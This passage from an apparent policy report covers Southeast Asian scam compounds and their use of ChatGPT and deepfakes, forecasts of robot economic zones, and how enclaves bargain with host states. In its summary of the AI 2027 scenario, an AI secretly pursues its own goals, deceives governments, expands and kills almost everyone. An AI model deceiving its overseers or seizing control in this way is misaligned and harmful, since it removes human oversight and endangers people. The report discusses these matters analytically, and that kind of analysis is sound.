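The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost $18–37 billion to scams in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is $88.3–114.1 billion. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) seems to compare the upper ends of the two ranges. According to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026), the new estimate also includes Australia and New Zealand, so some of the increase may come from counting more countries.

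Neither range measures what the compounds earn, because the estimates leave out victims in America and Europe and may include frauds run from somewhere else. Interpol estimates that scam centres in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines take in close to $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Interpol reports a sharp rise in cybercrime and scams across Asia*.

In 2023, the UN Human Rights Office cited credible sources indicating that at least 120,000 people might be held in scam compounds in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The United States Institute of Peace separately estimated that at least 85,000 foreigners worked in compounds in Laos. The three figures total 305,000.

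OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem*, published in February 2026, puts the number of people working in the scams across the region at at least 300,000, including those who came willingly. This total is so close to the sum of the older figures that it probably isn't a new count. OHCHR interviewed survivors and drew on other sources, some of them confidential. It also used satellite images to show where compounds are, but such images can't show how many people sleep in a new dormitory or want to leave.

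### What the gangs use AI for

The most detailed evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work.

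Workers used AI to translate messages, draft replies and sound like the wealthy professionals they were pretending to be. Face-swapping software let them match a false identity in short video calls. Fewer than 35 percent of interviewees described more ambitious trials, such as having one worker use AI to talk to several victims at once. The researchers recruited many of the interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the results show that AI was common in the compounds these people knew but don't measure how common it was across the industry.

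Other evidence is weaker. Interpol reports a steep rise in deepfakes, but that doesn't show how many came from compounds. UNODC has also documented generative AI and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. The compounds use ordinary AI services over the internet and need no advanced chips of their own, so they are not AI-rich enclaves of the kind Abu Dhabi's campus might become.

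Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish, although the work looks easy to automate. At one Myanmar operation, 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, almost entirely by text. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and gangs left the final request for money to their most skilled people.

The team also tested whether AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent and the human partners 18 percent, a difference of about six people. Installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have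 done better, but the AI agent ran on models that are now well out of date.

So far AI seems to help trafficked workers deceive more people without replacing the workers. The UN's resident coordinator in Laos said in 2026 that the number of trafficking victims was not decreasing (Burkhanov, in *Opening Remarks by Bakhodir Burkhanov, UN Resident Coordinator*). Gangs also still recruit people for their language skills, which they would have less reason to do if software handled the conversations.

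The cost advantage of forced labour may not last, because AI keeps getting cheaper. Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to fully automate the early stages of scams, partly because raids make large workforces risky. A gang that no longer needed captive workers could operate from a few rented rooms. Fewer people would suffer forced labour, but police would lose the escaped workers and conspicuous buildings that now lead them to the gangs.

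### Sanctions, power cuts and raids

When a host government won't police a zone, foreign governments usually can't send in their own officers, but they can target the zone's money and supplies or pressure the host.

Sanctions on individuals have achieved little by themselves. The United States sanctioned Zhao's network in 2018, but the Golden Triangle zone kept growing and had about 120,000 people by late 2024. American sanctions work mainly by cutting people off from dollars and American banks, but the zone used Chinese currency. Crisis Group visited in 2023 and saw gamblers exchange millions of dollars in cash for casino chips, apparently to launder money. Britain and the EU later sanctioned the militia leader behind Shwe Kokko, but business there continued.

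Seizing assets may hurt the operators more. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and sought forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing.

Thailand had more direct leverage over the compounds in Myanmar because it supplied much of their electricity and internet. In February 2025 it cut power, internet and fuel to several border areas. The cuts made fraud more expensive but did not end it. Operators could run generators, and The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025) reports that gangs across the region were switching to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

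They coincided with Chinese and Thai pressure on the militias, which released thousands of foreigners in early 2025. In October Myanmar's army moved into KK Park, and about 1,243 people of 28 nationalities fled to Thailand, according to The Nation's *Spotlight on Zhao Wei after KK Park scam crackdown*. Demolition followed at KK Park and Shwe Kokko, but the Thai news site Prachatai (2026) found that the scammers had not disappeared. Myanmar claims to have sent home 70,000 foreigners (New Lines Institute, 2026). In June 2026 a network of charities said that more than 5,300 people were still trapped near the Thai border, according to Laos News' *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers near Thailand-Myanmar border*.

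Prachatai reports that governments have begun prosecuting the alleged financiers and executives as well as the people who carry out the scams. This change may last longer than the demolitions. Thailand extradited She Zhijiang to China in November 2025.

### The crackdown in Laos and where the gangs went

In August 2024 Zhao and the provincial governor gave scam operators in the Golden Triangle two weeks to stop. By December, police had arrested and repatriated about 900 people. Many others left for Myanmar or Cambodia, while senior managers waited in Thailand or the Lao capital, Vientiane. Large numbers of people were back by January. The zone's management gave nine days' notice, in Chinese and Lao, of the next big inspection in November 2025, and warning suspects in advance like this would defeat almost any system for inspecting zones.

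The pressure still had an effect. The zone's population fell to 65,300 by July 2025, and GI-TOC found much less scam activity than in early 2024. Locals partly credited Lao, Chinese and Vietnamese police with the decline, according to Asia News Network's *Laos’ Golden Triangle special economic zone tries to clean up its act*. The United Wa State Army recalled its people, almost certainly because China wanted it to, and Zhao stopped appearing in public. The Lao government now says it controls the checkpoints.

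China probably made the biggest difference. Many of the zone's residents, tourists and investors are Chinese, and the Wa army depends on China's goodwill. Laos also asserted more control once China insisted, which suggests that it had earlier lacked the will more than the means.

Some of the business moved. GI-TOC reports growing scam activity in Vientiane, in Tachileik across the Myanmar border, and in Boten, another Lao special economic zone. *Police In Laos Bust Massive 10-Story Scam Center In Special Economic Zone* (Tomas, 2026) reports that police raided a ten-storey scam centre in Boten in July 2026 and arrested 135 people. Lao police caught more than 6,500 suspects nationwide in roughly the first nine months of the year, according to *Laos Cybercrime Crackdown Nets Over 6500 Scammers* (Kim, 2026). The arrests show that police were making more effort than before, but also how far the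 business had spread. Gangs have expanded as far as Africa and the Pacific islands, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, placed Laos under increased monitoring in February 2025, a step that can make foreign banks warier of Lao customers. Laos aims to finish the required reforms by January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Laos, partners boost cooperation in fight against scam networks* (2026). Financial pressure on the whole country may work better than sanctions on Zhao, because the government's inaction then also hurts honest Lao businesses and gives them a reason to complain.

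The Golden Triangle zone was showing signs of economic revival by November 2026, according to *Laos Cracksdown on Golden Triangle Scam Hubs* (Srisuk, 2026). Kings Romans says that investment in the zone has reached about $3.5 billion, but GI-TOC thinks the zone's reputation is too bad for tourism and ordinary trade to replace the money from casinos and scams. GI-TOC argues that Laos may have to reconsider the lease, which has 80 years left.

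## Zones for robots in scenarios of advanced AI

Some forecasters expect zones where AI runs the factories, robots do most of the work and governments suspend ordinary rules so that production can grow as fast as possible. These zones would be nearly the opposite of Southeast Asia's scam compounds, where gangs use AI to get more out of captive workers. Nobody has built one, but the forecasts contain the most ambitious argument for AI-rich enclaves, that the economy of even a tiny territory could eventually outgrow that of the country around it. Part of this argument can be tested against figures on today's robots and factories.

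### Elysium cities

In an early version of the idea that had little to do with factories, Munoz and Naqvi (2017) predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and Urbanization* that within two or three decades AI would make a few cities rich enough to govern themselves as city-states. They called these "Elysium cities", after the heaven of Greek myth and a 2013 film in which the rich live in orbit above an impoverished Earth.

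Munoz and Naqvi base their reasoning on two features of AI. One working program can serve everyone, so a city that develops a good AI tax accountant can sell it everywhere. AI also improves with experience, so the first city tends to stay ahead. In their example of five cities, city A draws investors and engineers from the other four, and city B may manage to follow. People whose jobs disappear leave for C, D and E, where employers still want human skills. Munoz and Naqvi call this "De-tech Migration". The poorer cities lose capital and talent just as large numbers of unemployed people arrive, which leads to unrest. A and B eventually set up their own security, perhaps adopt a blockchain currency, and stop sharing their wealth with the rest of the country.

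Próspera and Dubai's financial centre received legal powers first, in the hope that wealth would follow. An Elysium city gets rich first and gains legal powers afterwards. Gaining those powers is the least convincing step, because a national government has an army and controls the surrounding roads and power lines, and Munoz and Naqvi don't explain why it would let its best taxpayers leave.

Their first feature also works against concentration. If one program can serve everyone, people in city E can use it without moving, and it can run on computers almost anywhere. Owners in city A may receive the profits, but the work doesn't have to happen there.

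Munoz and Naqvi wanted governments to spread AI development evenly across regions. They also wanted to stop any one company from combining data, machine-learning software and robotics. Robots tie AI to a place more firmly than data or software do, because they have to be made in a factory.

### The robot zones in AI 2027

Robot factories are central to the later part of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones for robots.

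In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that secretly has its own goals. During 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own government that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries respond by creating networks of zones where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for high pay, the reverse of De-tech Migration. AI tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each factory. The zones produce some weapons and consumer goods, but mostly more factories and machines.

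In this scenario, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. They are overcrowded by late 2029, so governments open more around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean, and is growing too fast to avoid polluting its surroundings. It then gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

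In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to an AI that its staff can understand and control. The two countries announce their zones in February 2028 and have them running by May. OpenBrain starts by converting car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car plants might produce 100,000 robots a month, and the company expects to reach a million by the middle of the year. Humans survive, although a very small group controls the AI.

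Kokotajlo et al. assume that a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year. Trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster at first, because the zones can buy equipment they can't yet make. Overall, growth in the scenario speeds up roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude). The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so this would mean doubling about every eight months.

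The main evidence is a rough calculation about Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The factory probably weighs well under a million tons and produces 750,000 cars a year, or about 1.5 million tons, so it makes more than its own weight in less than a year. The scenario also mentions that insects can double their numbers in weeks and algae within a day. The Tesla comparison is closer to what a zone would do, but it leaves out the steelworks, battery plants and mines that supply the factory, which a robot economy would also have to reproduce.

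The dates in AI 2027 are less firm than its title suggests. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. Their median estimates, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. By the time of the note, Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030. AI 2027 had itself allowed for the progress it describes in 2027 to be up to five times slower, which would push the zones into the early 2030s. That delay would matter a great deal to governments, but it wouldn't change the argument for zones.

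### Why the most permissive place might grow first

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this kind of growth an "industrial explosion". In an ordinary economy, a company that wants to double its output needs more machines and usually more workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If robots can do the work, factories can make the additional workers. The new robots would build more factories, dig ore and install solar panels, and the larger economy would then make still more robots.

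Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides the transformation into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally factories build products atom by atom. Zones in the first phase would still create many jobs.

Once labour is no longer scarce, growth depends mainly on energy, materials, land and permission. Companies in many countries can buy copper and solar panels at similar prices, but how soon they can build depends on the local planning system. If robot production doubles every year, a place that takes three years longer to approve its first factory falls behind by a factor of eight. So the industry might begin wherever a government is most willing to allow it, and an enclave with its own rules could act sooner than a national parliament.

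Forethought's more recent *How fast is post AGI growth*, by the physicist Damon Binder, estimates how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. It uses input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, so it includes the steel and the mines missing from the Tesla comparison. Binder estimates that the economy would double about once a year, which supports the earlier argument. But he thinks this would hold even under heavy regulation. If so, a strict country could also grow extremely fast, and a permissive enclave would gain less from its looser rules.

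Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on another forum objected that the work shows such an explosion is possible but does little to show how likely it is. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### How long an enclave would take to match its host

Suppose a host country's economy is worth $100 billion and grows by 3 percent a year. An enclave inside it starts with output of $100 million, or 0.1 percent of the host's. If the enclave doubles every *d* years, the two are equal when

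0.001 × 2^(t/d) = 1.03^t

Taking logarithms gives the number of years:

t = ln 1,000 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ d − ln 1.03)

With yearly doubling, this is 6.91 ÷ (0.693 − 0.030), or about 10 years. With doubling every five years, it is 6.91 ÷ (0.139 − 0.030), or about 63 years.

The enclave's starting size matters little if it grows fast enough. An enclave that began ten times smaller would need another three and a half years if it doubled every year, but another 21 if it doubled every five years. Shenzhen's economy doubled about every 19 months in the early 1980s, but kept up that pace for only four years.

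The formula also assumes that the enclave can always get more of everything it needs. Suppose its power lines can support 16 times its original output. If output doubles every year, the enclave reaches that limit after four years, when it produces $1.6 billion, or 1.4 percent of the host's output. Unless it then uses less power per unit of output, it can grow only as fast as its power supply. The supply of imported chips could limit growth in the same way.

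| Growth of the enclave | Years until it matches the host |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10 |
| Doubles every two years | 22 |
| Doubles every five years | 63 |
| Doubles every year for four years, then grows 20 percent a year with its power supply | 32 |
| Doubles every year for four years, then has a fixed power supply | Never |

In the last case, the enclave's share of the economy starts to shrink as soon as the enclave reaches the limit. Its robots may be able to build almost anything, but one missing input is enough to stop its growth.

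### Chips, minerals and machine tools from outside

A small enclave would lack many inputs. Forethought points out that no country could make advanced chips alone without a severe loss of productivity, because the necessary machines and skills are spread across the world. In one of its examples, the United States cuts off trade after developing AGI, and everyone's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. An economy doubling every year could make up that loss in about 19 months, but only if it could eventually produce the missing goods itself. A zone of a few dozen square miles doesn't have the mines, oilfields and chip factories that the United States would start from.

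AI 2027 gives an example of this weakness. In 2026 its fictional China builds a "Centralized Development Zone" for AI at a nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for researchers. By early 2028, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on China are slowing its AI research by 40 percent. The most promising targets are mostly things the zone gets from outside, including chips and power.

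The usual reply is that an enclave with the best AI could buy whatever it lacked. One of the people behind AI 2027 argues in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that an AI company could sell software, games and new drugs, then spend the money on raw materials and labour. Once its robots could supply themselves, it would no longer need customers. He thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else this way if it had a large enough lead in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

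Another participant doubts that suppliers would cooperate. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The AI 2027 contributor replies that the AI company could buy ASML, lure away its suppliers and staff, or hack it and steal its data. Some of those methods would probably provoke the blockade that his argument assumes won't happen.

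He also considers an example in which Israel has a six-month lead and 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, while the United States has more than ten times as much. He concedes that the United States would probably catch up fast, so he has to stipulate that it can't for another six months. A zone inside a poor country would have far less computing power than Israel does here, and its host country could close the road to it.

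### Competition from large states

Large countries can also waive their own rules. In AI 2027 the zones belong to the American and Chinese governments, whose countries already have the car factories, engineers and chips. No independent charter city or Gulf free zone sets one up before them, and people in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch "uneasily" as their countries lose influence. Other forecasters have imagined AI-run companies moving to lightly regulated places in the early 2030s, then falling behind once the United States and China subsidise robots within their own borders.

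An enclave's advantage would therefore depend on how long its larger rivals hesitated. If a rival started with a robot industry ten times as big and both industries doubled every year, the enclave would need a head start of 3.3 years to draw level. Democracies sometimes take longer than that to approve a power line, so such a delay is conceivable. But Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, since countries that hold back see others getting ahead. If he is right, the first successful robot zone would give every large government a reason to copy it.

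Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. Such a government can clear land and override objections without giving a zone its own legal system. That would make charter cities less useful as a route to fast growth, because the countries most able to grant a zone broad permissions might have the least need for one.

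Forethought's growth model is even less favourable to small places. It uses a curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. If an enclave a thousandth of its host's size had the same technology and didn't trade with the host, it would start out growing a thousandth as fast.

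Trade changes this, because the enclave then grows as part of a larger economy. But Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, since the others could otherwise trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could pass half after developing AGI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. An enclave would have to pass half starting from a fraction of 1 percent.

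Physical industry might not move to a new zone. Forethought expects American AI to direct German workers in existing German factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States and AI companies would compete for customers there. Germany would then have the new robots, and probably the next generation of factories too. By the same reasoning, AI would bring more growth to places that already make things, such as Shenzhen, than to an undeveloped coast with a generous charter.

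The AI 2027 contributor thinks Germany would have trouble learning to make such products independently. If AI speeds up progress a hundredfold, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, so whatever German engineers copied would already be obsolete. The reply is that Germany might rent AI almost as good as the leader's, since rival American companies would want its business. Whether an enclave could keep its methods to itself therefore depends a lot on whether one company has a monopoly on the best AI, and it would be hard with several competing sellers.

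### Who would buy the products

Robots don't buy consumer goods, and people outside the zones who had lost their wages would have less to spend. In AI 2027, weak consumer demand hardly slows the zones, because most of their output goes into building more factories and governments buy the weapons. An economy can grow for a long time by reinvesting its output, provided that somebody pays for its imports.

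A zone needs customers most at the beginning, when it depends on foreign chips, copper and machine tools and has to sell something abroad or attract investors who expect it to. Countries trying to protect their own factories could put tariffs on its goods, and a small zone would be more exposed to these than the United States or China, which have large markets and armies. If the zone became self-sufficient, it could ignore foreign buyers, though its owners might then question what purpose the factories served. The zone's agreement with its host would determine who receives the income.

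### Robots and data centres today

Current production is far below a million advanced robots a month. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, which already do useful factory work, was about 570,000 and has been doubling only every eight years.

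The word "robot" also covers many kinds of machine. Companies already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month includes vehicles and specialised factory equipment. If all of them were humanoids, humanoid output would have to rise 750-fold from its 2025 level. Even if output kept doubling every six months, a trend Denain and Rivière consider unreliable, that would take almost five years.

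Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think that by the end of 2030 companies could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, that five to ten million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. In AI 2027, the zones make 12 million robots of all kinds a year by the end of 2028. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots and assume that humans manage the expansion. In AI 2027, superintelligence converts factories about five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War.

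The most immediate shortage is of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Existing factories could supply enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if their entire output went to humanoids. Permission to operate robots wouldn't relieve that shortage, but quick approval for a gear factory might help.

Building speed is better evidence for zones. A new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China and usually takes more than two years in the West. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and its district joined the city's free-trade zone during construction. But the plant was also in one of the world's largest industrial regions, and American companies can convert an existing car factory in six to ten months without a zone.

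Land for assembly is a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or around four square miles. That is less than half the area of the Abu Dhabi compute campus. The factories would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people at first. Producing the gears, motors and metals would take much more space, but most of them would probably come from elsewhere.

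Data centres can already grow at the speeds in AI 2027. If the Abu Dhabi campus goes from its first 200 megawatts to a gigawatt by mid-2028, its capacity will have doubled about every eight months. AI 2027 cites a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, though it treats the figure with great caution. Musk built it in Memphis, under ordinary local government. Neither site makes its own chips, so each can keep growing only while factories elsewhere supply them.

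## How enclaves and host states bargain

Even if an enclave grew as fast as AI 2027 forecasts, the host state might gain little unless it had negotiated a share. How good a deal each side gets depends on what it can withhold and how easily the other side could find a replacement.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Owner | Powers it holds | What it needs from the host | What the host gets | Patron state | How disputes end |
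|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | The Chinese state, with private companies as tenants | Some business rules of its own | Finance, infrastructure and political backing | Jobs, exports and tested reforms | None | Beijing decides |
| Próspera | An American company | Its own commercial law, taxes and arbitration | Legal recognition | 12 percent of the zone's tax revenue, and some jobs | None, though a trade treaty protects its investors | Repeal, then international arbitration |
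| Dubai's financial centre | Dubai's government | Its own commercial law and courts | Police, visas, power and water | Rent, fees and foreign companies | None | A joint tribunal, or the ruler's decree |
| Abu Dhabi campus | An Emirati company close to the state, with American tenants | No separate law | Land, power and air defence | Computing and closer ties to Washington | United States | Negotiation between governments |
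| Network states | Private founders, mostly renting | None | Visas, leases and licences | Guests' spending | None | The host closes the site, as in Johor |
| Freedom Cities and computing zones | Private developers, partly on federal land | Exemptions (proposed) or faster permits | An act of Congress, or grid connections | Investment and housing | None | Ordinary courts and elections |
| Scam compounds | Private operators | Control over who leaves, mostly illegal | Protection and electricity | Payments to militias and officials, little for the treasury | None | Raids, usually after foreign pressure |
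| Robot zones (imagined) | Governments and AI companies | Exemption from most rules | Chips, minerals and power | Weapons and fast growth | None | Unknown |

As with the scam compounds, the outcome of a dispute depends less on formal powers than on how much each side would lose if the relationship broke down. Honduras would lose little if Próspera failed, while the UAE and the United States would both lose a lot if they fell out over the Abu Dhabi campus.

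Only the Abu Dhabi campus clearly has a patron, but other hosts of AI may acquire one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, found that those operated by American companies account for a disproportionate share of the investment, especially for AI. In July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago signed preliminary agreements with US companies for data centres of 300 and 150 megawatts, and the US government helped bring the parties together (Gibbs, 2026, *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers*). A small country in that position is bargaining with a company whose home government also controls the supply of chips.

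### Promises that bind the next government

Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion plant that would earn $200 million a year after running costs. The government promises to take only $10 million a year in tax, because a higher rate might send the company elsewhere. Once the plant is running, the company will keep it open as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A new government could therefore take $150 million a year, and the company would still keep the plant open.

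The company can work this out in advance. If it expects to keep only $50 million a year, it will need 20 years to recover its money, and it probably won't build. The host then loses the plant, even if the government making the promise meant to keep it. This commitment problem arises because a government can't bind its successors, so investors discount what it offers.

Writing a promise to investors into law helps only partly, since a later legislature can usually repeal it. Honduras went further and amended its constitution. But according to a legal alert from Deloitte, the Supreme Court found that the zones violated older articles that cannot be amended, covering the national territory, the justice system and economic planning. Deloitte argues that investors' rights should survive under international law, and Próspera's arbitration claim rests on roughly the same argument.

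A promise that no later government could break would solve the problem completely, but it would also deny voters a say for 50 years, including voters who weren't born when the government made it. Compensation is a reasonable compromise because it lets a country change its mind if it pays. It is difficult to set an amount that deters opportunism without making an unpopular zone too expensive to close.

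### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how this problem develops and called it the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the steps. At first a foreign company can choose among several countries and has skills the host lacks, so it gets generous terms. After it has built a mine or plant, it can't take its investment away, and the host can hold that investment hostage. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business and could replace the foreign company. If profits turn out higher than expected, the original terms start to look unfair. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes over the business.

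Chile nationalised its American-owned copper mines in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by enlisting the US government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

Manufacturers have generally kept more of their bargaining power than mining companies. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Power could shift to the host when the technology was mature and the subsidiary did little business across borders. Where technology kept changing, the company lost power very slowly and might even gain it. According to research that Eden and colleagues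 cite, the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter its market, and weaker once local suppliers depended on those carmakers.

### What changes with data centres

Like a mine, a data centre can't move, but most of its value is in equipment that ages quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost and that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years.

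This affects how much the host can hold hostage. At the $38 million per megawatt estimated for Abu Dhabi's first buildings, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $3.8 billion, of which about $3.04 billion would be computing equipment. Suppose the equipment loses its value evenly over five years and everything else over 20. After *t* years, up to the fifth, the value in billions of dollars is

value = 3.04 × (1 − t/5) + 0.76 × (1 − t/20)

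The company has $3.8 billion at risk on the first day, $1.9 billion after three years and less than $0.6 billion after five. If it then installs new chips, the amount rises to $3.6 billion. The host's bargaining power therefore peaks just after each delivery of chips and declines until the next one. Every few years the company decides again whether to invest in the country, a choice that Vernon's mining companies made mostly at the start.

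The host has a more lasting advantage if the site has a large power connection, because these are scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, so a company could lose a lot by leaving a working site for one that would open a year later. The host can also hurt the company without seizing anything, by cutting off its electricity. A data centre of that size earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, so a month's outage would cost the company about that much.

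Models and money are much harder for a host state to hold. A company can copy a model to another country within hours, and the copy left behind will fall out of date without the developer's updates. It can also have its local subsidiary pay the foreign parent a large fee for using the model, so that most of the profit appears in the parent's accounts. Tax authorities can challenge such fees, but it is hard to say what a unique model should cost.

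AI therefore weakens the host's traditional threats of seizure and higher profit taxes more than its threat to interrupt the business. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries with data centres to members of the oil cartel OPEC, and think even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could give a country or bloc real influence if it could credibly threaten to shut that computing down. That seems plausible for a bloc, but a small country acting alone would lose income and might anger the patron that supplies its chips.

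Hosts compete before construction begins. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Trinidad and Tobago, Mauritius and Malaysia are all seeking AI data centres. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes a secretive process in the United States that sets places against one another and rushes local officials into complicated negotiations.

Many hosts may be offering tax breaks when they would do better to offer speed. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, losing typical American state tax breaks costs a data centre $338 million, about as much as a seven-month delay. A government that could get a project running seven months sooner could therefore refuse the tax break and remain about as attractive. The model relies on public data and many assumptions, so its exact figures matter less than the ranking. An advantage from speed can also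 disappear. In the model, a data centre's lifetime value is 3.5 percent higher in the UAE than in the United States, but a long war with Iran would make it 7.8 percent lower.

If a fast-growing robot zone became self-sufficient, its host would have less to withhold, so power might shift toward the zone, the opposite of what Vernon described. A host that expected this would want to secure a permanent share at the start.

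### The host's accounts

A comparison shows why that share matters. Suppose a factory zone and an AI campus each produce $1 billion of value added (the value of their output minus the cost of goods and services bought from others). The factory zone pays 40 percent of this in wages and 5 percent in tax, and spends an amount equal to another 10 percent on local supplies. The AI campus spends the same on tax and local supplies but pays only 3 percent in wages.

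| Millions of dollars a year | Factory zone | AI campus | AI campus with a matching tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| Local purchases | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tax | 50 | 50 | 420 |
| Total left in the host country | 550 | 180 | 550 |

The matching tax rate is

(550 − 30 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 42%

The rate on profit would have to be higher still. If a quarter of value added went to replacing worn-out equipment, profit before tax would be 72 percent of value added, and the tax would have to take 58 percent of that profit. Norway charges 78 percent on oil profits, but oil companies can't move its oil fields to another country. The host could also make up the difference with a larger AI campus. At the original 5 percent tax, a campus about three times as large would leave as much in the country as the factory zone.

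These figures are illustrative, and the factory's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because some of its workers would otherwise have other jobs. But 3 percent may be too high for a data centre. If a 100-megawatt site earned $2.4 billion a year and employed 200 people at $60,000 each, wages would be half a percent of revenue.

Published job figures are hard to compare. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists about 26,500 jobs for Google's $2 billion investment in Malaysia and 3,500 a year for Amazon's $6.2 billion. That is about $75,000 of investment per job at Google and $1.8 million at Amazon. The companies are almost certainly counting different things, and Google's figure probably includes jobs in the wider economy. Aykut and colleagues find that most of the jobs come during construction. Trinidad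 and Tobago's government expects more than 5,000 jobs from its three new agreements, but one of them is for restarting a steel plant.

Tax can bring in much more. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, expected nearly $900 million in tax from them in fiscal year 2025, or about $2,000 per resident. Much of this comes from a local tax on computer equipment. Moving profits abroad doesn't reduce this tax, since an assessor can see whether the servers are in the county. Few new hosts will match Loudoun, which built up its industry over decades. Governments that offer tax exemptions to attract data centres also give up this kind of income.

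Higher electricity prices can reduce the host's gains. If electricity supply doesn't keep up with demand from AI, retail prices could rise by 8 or 9 percent by 2030, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate that Aykut and colleagues cite. A host can avoid passing the whole increase on to households. Texas makes large users share the cost of expanding the grid, and Oregon has a separate tariff for them.

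A country can also benefit from AI without hosting it. Aykut and colleagues cite an estimate that AI was worth $247 billion to 11 Asia-Pacific economies in 2024, or 1.6 percent of their output, mostly because it made companies more productive. Many of those companies could have rented computing from abroad. A host that cares mainly about productivity might get more from training people to use AI than from subsidising data centres.

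### Costa Rica's missing AI campus

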